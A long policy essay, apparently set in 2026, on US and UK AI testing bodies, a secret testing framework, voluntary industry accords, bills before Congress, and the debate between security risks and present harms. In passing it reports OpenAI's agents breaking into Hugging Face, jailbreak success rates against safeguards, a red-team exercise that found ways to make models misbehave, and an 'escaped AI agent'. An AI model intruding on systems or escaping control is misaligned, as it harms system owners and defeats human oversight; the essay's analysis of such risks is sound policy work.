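Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AISI found but none that CAISI found. AISI may be better at finding them, which would be unsurprising given its budget, or CAISI may have found some and reported them privately.

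By November CAISI had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) adds that its officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement makes it hard to establish who decided what the centre should test or withhold because, unlike a formal transfer, it doesn't produce a document that Congress could examine.

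### The framework since August

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline, but it did not publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The threshold is secret and the order classifies the benchmark, but the order does not classify the framework. An official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" a document merely because it was unclassified.

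The framework leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3. That is fair, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer. But because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, the framework gives defenders a little notice of a new cyber ability and does nothing about the downloadable models that later have it too.

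The White House still hadn't published the text of its AI testing framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the national cyber director's office then declined to produce the key documents. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed questions outsiders still couldn't answer in mid-October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

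Since then the administration has relied more on companies policing themselves. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

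On 3 December the companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone will be able to ask a company in January who its auditor is, but they don't set a standard for the quality of the audit.

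Outside the accord, the government has some ways to pressure AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several of them for unfair or deceptive practices, and the law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony and documents. A company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry it out could face a deception claim, even if the promise was voluntary.

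### Britain's access to American models

American secrecy also affected AISI. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access, the first time it had left AISI out of testing before release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Cairncross's office asked the two companies later that month to hold back new models until a US review. A senior American official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which fits the official's account only if American reviewers had examined the model first.

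In Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Bloomberg reported that a British official had confirmed the request. The American reasoning has some merit, because a government that learns what a new model can do before others do has time to protect its own systems. But the UK agency, the best-funded team of testers, starts later and may have less time to warn the developer before launch.

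Access resumed by 12 October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change and gave some of the credit to a summit with King Charles III. AISI's access to the models it is supposed to test is fragile because it depends on a minister's diplomacy and a royal meeting. The extra £120 million will pay for more testers and computers, but AISI would have little use for them if Washington blocked access again.

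### Should review be mandatory?

The administration's argument for voluntary review is mostly about speed. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quoted Sacks, who called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because developers can complete the government's tests alongside their other launch preparations. Sacks also said the framework should apply only to models with a real step up in cyber capability, not to every minor update.

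AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90, so a 90-day wait could leave an American company well behind a rival that doesn't wait. But rapid growth is also a reason not to make the review too short, because more capable models take longer to test, and a team with a 30-day limit will have to examine a much more capable model next year than this year.

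The other argument for voluntary access is that developers already cooperate. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that they were already giving CAISI models before release, and that sharing them a few weeks earlier would need no new law. It warned that any "regulatory choke point" would become a political tool for later administrations. Voluntary access can also be more useful to testers. AISI's most informative tests used models that developers had willingly supplied without the usual filters, whereas a company forced to hand over a model may do no more than the law requires.

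Some of the pressure for compulsory review comes from the president's own side. Tech Policy Press' *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) described a letter from 62 conservative non-profit leaders, clergy, professors and policymakers who wanted mandatory testing and government approval before release. OpenAI has also called for mandatory testing by CAISI, independent audits and whistleblower protection. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggested that OpenAI had business reasons as well as safety concerns, since such rules would favour large companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

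Voluntary review works badly on the developer that most needs reviewing. If five companies submit their models and a sixth refuses, the sixth saves time and avoids an awkward finding, and the government learns nothing about its model. Supporters can answer that all the leading American developers have taken part so far. It's not clear how much this proves, because since June they have taken part knowing what happened to Anthropic.

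The events of 2026 weaken the claim that a voluntary scheme protects companies from arbitrary power. A law that set out a test, a deadline and a right of appeal would have protected Anthropic and OpenAI better. If courts treat a model's output as protected speech, a licensing law will need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review anyway, and the government will have to justify each refusal. A badly written law could still be worse than the present arrangement, since it would give a hostile administration a permanent power instead of an improvised one.

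A law would also need a way to decide which models to examine. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any threshold, whether public or classified, should only select models for closer examination, which should cover dangerous capabilities, changes made after training, and the developer's release plans. Someone should also have authority to update the criteria. The present order selects models based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at biology but poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

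### Bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the most ambitious proposal, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, more than six times its present funding, and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would then license independent organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. The draft stalled because it would have overridden too many state laws for most Democrats to accept, and its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

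The AI Security and Innovation Act is more modest. It would write CAISI into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it. The House Science Committee considered the bill in late June. Members had hoped to add more money, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by another committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do what it does now "but maybe a little bit better". The main gain would be that a later commerce secretary could not abolish the centre with an announcement.

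The same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which concerns the developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill after the elections and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

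The elections on 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that haven't passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will still need at least four Republican votes in the Senate to pass most bills, because overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto, assuming that every member voted.

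A bill that makes CAISI permanent and gives it slightly more money could probably get those four senators' votes, because Republicans such as Obernolte and Budd already support the centre's work. Mandatory approval of models would be much harder to pass. But the new majority can investigate without the president's consent. From January, its committee chairs will be able to subpoena the unpublished framework and the records of the June decisions, although the administration may resist.

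House Republicans and Democrats have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. They want it to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. The perceived need for such a group suggests that Congress now expects to hear little from CAISI.

### Where should such a body sit?

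NIST's main advantage is that companies trust it. It has no power to punish them, so they risk little by showing it an unfinished model, and its tradition of publishing methods lets outsiders find mistakes. But nobody has to act on its findings, and a more powerful office can push it aside, as happened in June. Its parent department also exists to promote American business, and Transformer reported that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State for this reason. Energy has the nuclear laboratories and a lot of computing power.

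A security agency such as the NSA knows more about real attackers than CAISI does. It can compare a model's behavior with the methods hostile states use, which CAISI can't do in its unclassified work. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and a model that finds unknown flaws would help it do that, so it may be slow to tell a developer about an ability it would like to use. Security agencies are also used to secrecy, although Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, regularly publishes advice and warnings.

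An independent regulator could combine technical staff with legal powers. The US Congress created one for nuclear power in the 1970s. It split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated reactors, and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The EU combines the two roles for AI, since the European Commission both enforces the AI Act and funds programmes to help European AI companies. A separate AI regulator would take years to set up and might struggle to hire, because AI companies pay far more than governments do. Its independence would depend on whether a president could dismiss its leaders at will.

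Dividing the work among several institutions may be better than giving it all to one. A technical institute with a basis in law could test models and publish what it safely can. The NSA could supply classified tests and intelligence about attackers. A regulator could have the power to delay or withdraw a model, but it would have to give the developer written reasons and defend them before a judge within days. Coordination would take time, and the three bodies could blame one another when something goes wrong. But if this arrangement had existed in June, Anthropic would have known which test Fable had failed, and a court could have asked to see the result.

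## Does a focus on long-term security risks neglect present harms?

CAISI concentrates on security risks, and AISI has instructions to leave bias to others. The test that Fable failed in June 2026, whatever it was, presumably did not measure whether the model treats job applicants fairly. Some critics object that the focus on security takes money and attention from people AI already harms. Others object to what security agencies leave out or keep secret, or argue that officials are confusing safety with beating China.

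### Limited money and attention

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks while resources are limited. It also accepts that developers must eventually deal with existential risk, which in this debate usually means the risk of human extinction.

The argument for putting present harms first depends on the long-term danger being remote as well as on money being short, because scarcity alone doesn't establish which a government should address first. In July 2025 the commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician. By November 2026 METR thought that AI doing AI research probably explained most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

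Loi, Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025) for AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the arithmetic some people use to rank them. If extinction would prevent 10 trillion future lives, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 10 million lives, which outweighs almost any present harm. They point out that the probability is a personal judgement, and that the calculation leaves out dignity and rights because they are hard to count.

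Loi and colleagues also suspect that such calculations favour dangers with short causal chains that are easy to model. Human rights violations, for example, could weaken a democracy until it can no longer respond to a crisis. They consider this a comparably plausible route to collapse, but say it gets far less attention from people who worry about the distant future.

This is a good criticism of *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, but most official arguments don't depend on that view. The British risk register covers the next two to five years, and California's law sets its threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries. The point about personal judgement also applies to governments, which have to rely on expert estimates too.

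*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' concern with extinction can hide harms in poorer ones, such as the misinformation campaigns that Kenya experienced before large language models existed.

The usual reply is that governments can do both. Sætra and Danaher compare the problem to that of a chemical company, which has to prevent spills this year and also plan for a future in which its carbon-intensive business may not survive. A competent board addresses both in proportion to the risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. But Sætra and Danaher accept that the critics have a stronger case if scientific, public or regulatory attention is scarce. The dispute is therefore partly about whether concern about one kind of risk does in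 fact crowd out concern about the other.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their version, talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on future systems.

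Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that worry about long-term risks increases investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. The paper also assesses arguments rather than budgets, so it can show that critics haven't proved their case but not that they are wrong.

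### Do warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim directly. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

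Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, or how much impact it would have. The table shows how the existential headlines changed ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (3,000 Americans) | +0.12 |
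| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | +0.07 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (same people) | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 effect remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real, a 5% threshold would still produce three or four false positives on average.

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, which is less than 5% of the scale's range and narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The published figures for the third experiment imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the same effect, which excludes a fall that large. But everyone in that experiment was American, so its results can't rule out an effect among British readers.

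The headlines did increase people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming articles don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, because participants gave their ratings in the same session in which they read the headlines.

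Public concern also differs from an agency's budget. A participant can rate both risks 9 out of 10, but an official who moves two of ten testers from hiring software to cyberattacks has two fewer people testing hiring software. Ministers also respond to lobbying, allies and the latest crisis, which the experiments did not include. A review of research on how people humanise AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open its effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Answering those questions requires evidence of what the agencies did.

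### What AISI dropped and started

When AISI changed its name in 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute called national security an "essential duty of any government", according to UKAuthority. But he said the country still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes him complaining that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias from AISI's scope without a clear plan to deal with it elsewhere.

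The technology department told UKTN (2025) that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". This is only partly convincing, because when the government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised that the institute would examine risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to loss of control. Bias was therefore in the original remit, although the institute may never have done much work on it.

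Peter Kyle's written statement to Parliament was a better answer. Its full text (Parallel Parliament, 2025) mentions the Fairness Innovation Challenge, through which the department supports work on bias in AI. But AISI has since moved to the Cabinet Office, so the government's best testers no longer work in the department Kyle said would handle bias. If an employer builds a discriminatory hiring tool on a frontier model, each department could easily assume the other is investigating it.

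When AISI changed its name, it also took on more work on some present harms. It set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office to study ways to stop abusers from using AI to make child sexual abuse images. A House of Lords committee had warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee's list of near-term security risks included cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, and at least two of these are now central to AISI's work. In Britain, then, the dispute is largely about which present harms the institute should study. A security institute will tend to choose harms caused by criminals or hostile states over those such as biased hiring tools, which usually involve neither.

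Some critics wanted less attention to risk of any kind. The Center for Data Innovation said in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the government should have turned AISI into an institute that helps people use AI.

### What NIST dropped and started

In March 2025 NIST sent members of its AI consortium a new agreement that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update. The earlier agreement had encouraged members to find and fix model biases related to gender, race, age or wealth, B&T reported. The AI Action Plan then directed NIST to remove several social topics from its AI risk framework. NIST describes the revision as still in progress on its page for the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023).

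These changes are weak evidence that a focus on security causes neglect, because the administration objected to fairness work itself. On the day the administration published the plan, President Trump signed an order against "woke" AI. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order bars federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots show partisan bias, which the order defines to include diversity, equity and inclusion. The digital rights group EFF (2025) objected that the plan also targeted measures to reduce racial and gender bias in what models write. The administration would probably have cut the fairness work even if it had no interest in cyberattacks.

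The shift also kept some of NIST's security research from being published. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) describes a two-day exercise in October 2024 in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, including by producing misinformation, exposing private data, and helping to plan a cyberattack. NIST finished its report near the end of the Biden administration but never released it. The Action Plan later proposed a similar exercise.

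NIST has kept more of its general work than the change of language suggests. In May 2026 it reorganised the consortium into six task groups. It restarted one on chemical and biological security, but others cover evaluation methods, documentation, and ways to assess the risks and effects of AI in use. One group has "bias" in its name, but it works with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts, so it is unlikely to help someone wrongly denied a bank loan.

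| | Dropped or halted | Kept | Started or restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Bias; freedom of speech | Tests of frontier models | Criminal misuse team |
| NIST, including CAISI | Fairness goals for consortium members; most public model assessments | Tests of frontier models; general work on AI measurement | Chemical and biological security group; standards for AI agents; guidance for critical infrastructure |

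*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes the agent work as a CAISI initiative to make agents secure and able to work together. The infrastructure guidance began with a concept note in April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Critics who say NIST has abandoned AI safety are therefore wrong, but nothing in the right-hand column of the table is mainly about discrimination or jobs.

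The critics' complaint about secrecy has better support, because White House officials halted most of CAISI's public assessments. Hindustan Times also reported that a national security memo from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI.

Security isn't the only cause of secrecy, though. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since 2024, when the consortium's name still included "safety". ABC News drew a contrast with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public. The comparison suits a model's refusal rate better than the details of an attack, which, unlike crash data, could help people cause harm.

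### Competitiveness and safety thresholds

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the security agenda is lowering safety standards for AI in defence and critical infrastructure, and they want those standards raised. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power.

Khlaaf and West start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped create modern risk analysis during the Cold War. In Starr's account, experts estimate the size of a risk, and society decides through its institutions how much risk to accept. That decision sets a threshold above which somebody has to act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West argue that no democratic process has set such a limit for AI, so developers and AI safety organisations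 choose their own, and justify faster adoption by pointing to a race with China. They call the result "safety revisionism".

Khlaaf and West give the example of the *safety case*, which in engineering is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They object that AI developers now apply the term to claims that specify no number or setting, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no test that approves vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a high score on a general benchmark can't show that a model is safe to run a substation or select military targets.

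Khlaaf and West also cite the levels that engineers use to grade protective systems:

| Safety Integrity Level | How often the system fails when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% |
| 2 | 0.1–1% |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% |

In CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the American models answered 8% of malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, which would roughly place their safeguards at only level 1. Even that overstates their protection, because attackers can reuse a jailbreak that works. To show that a safeguard meets level 4, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, by the rule of three.

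The same evaluation supports the complaint about competitiveness. The announcement combined security findings with findings on price, performance and popularity, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates". But MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's warnings that it was not asserting any model's superiority and that its measurements had known limitations. An 8% failure rate looks excellent compared with DeepSeek's 94%, but poor against a fixed safety threshold.

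Khlaaf and West's proposed alternative also has difficulties. Jackson and colleagues point out that traditional risk assessment requires engineers to specify how a system might fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose AI model in an open-ended environment. Testing a model in one setting also reveals little about misuse, because the attacker chooses the setting. And in April 2025, Khlaaf and West treated claims that AI systems could cause harm autonomously as speculative, but OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face.

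A reasonable answer is to require both kinds of test. AISI and CAISI can test what an attacker could do with a model, and a power company that wants to use the same model should still have to show that its whole system meets the existing safety threshold.

Khlaaf and West's argument about who should decide is harder to answer. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on how much risk is acceptable, including how many deaths, and admit that this could take years or decades. California's legislators have begun this by defining which catastrophes count, but they haven't said what probability of one is acceptable. The cyber threshold is secret and applied by the director of the NSA, which is close to what Khlaaf and West fear.

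### The case for concentrating on security

Supporters of the security focus can also argue that some of the harms it aims to prevent are irreversible. A bank can reconsider a rejected loan application and compensate the applicant, but nobody can reverse the deaths from an engineered pandemic. The argument is weaker for most cyberattacks, because companies can restore their systems, and some present harms are irreversible too.

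Markets also provide too little protection against very large harms. Suppose a developer worth £20 billion could cause £500 billion of damage. It can lose at most £20 billion, so it has little financial reason to prevent the other £480 billion. A company that sells a biased hiring tool can usually afford to compensate the people it harms, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it more reason to be careful.

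Existing institutions deal with many present harms. A rejected applicant can sue under discrimination law, and a bank's regulator can demand its loan files. But this works only if people know something has gone wrong. Someone who doesn't know software gave their application a low score has no reason to sue, and the public learned of officials' concerns about the Medicare pilot only after a lawsuit. Courts and regulators also need reliable ways to test AI systems, which NIST is well placed to develop.

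The best argument for specialised institutes is that only governments can combine secret intelligence with access to unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings. A university can audit a hiring tool with paired CVs, but it can't check a model's answers against secret nuclear weapons designs. This is a good reason for CAISI and AISI to concentrate on security, provided that another public body has the money and staff to work on bias.

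### Shared work and real choices

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic harms and others. Much of the work on standards doesn't require such a line. Whether an agent broke into a server or a chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, an incident report should record what the system did, whom it affected and when the operator noticed. Testers need to know whether a score predicts what happens in real use, both for a hiring tool and for a simulated cyberattack. An auditor with independent access to a model could look for both discrimination and dangerous abilities, although the second may require people with security clearance.

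Sætra and Danaher mention a proposal for people focused on long-term AI risks and people focused on present harms to cooperate on algorithm audits and bans on military AI. Loi and colleagues are doubtful, because they think no real dialogue is possible while one side always gives extinction more weight in its calculations.

Spending beyond this shared work requires choosing between present harms and long-term risks. Suppose £5 million a year would pay either for audits of five banks like the one in the earlier lending example, or for the safeguard that halves the added risk of an AI-enabled blackout. If the audits prevent 2,000 wrongful refusals a year at each bank, and each refusal costs the applicant £1,000, they prevent £10 million of harm a year. Using the earlier invented figures, the safeguard prevents £150 million of harm on the central estimate, but estimates range from £5.6 million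 to about £4 billion.

The safeguard is the better choice on expected losses unless the true risk is near the bottom of the range. But the benefit of the audits is much more certain, and the £1,000 figure doesn't measure the value of equal treatment. The harm may also fall repeatedly on the same people, because an applicant rejected by one bank's software may be assessed by the same software at the next. Starr observed that, under some value systems, a year of disability for one person is worse than a day for each of 365 people. A minister who shares that view could reasonably fund the audits.

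Openness can also involve a tradeoff between studying present harms and limiting security risks. If a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can study its biases without asking permission, but anyone can modify the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Giving only approved researchers supervised access reduces this risk, but it lets the developer or the government decide who can study the model.

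Monitoring conflicts with privacy in a similar way. A developer that scans conversations for signs of weapons research will also scan the conversations of patients and journalists. If it keeps the logs for a year instead of 90 days, the victims of an escaped AI agent have longer to find out what happened, but a hacker can steal about four times as many private conversations.
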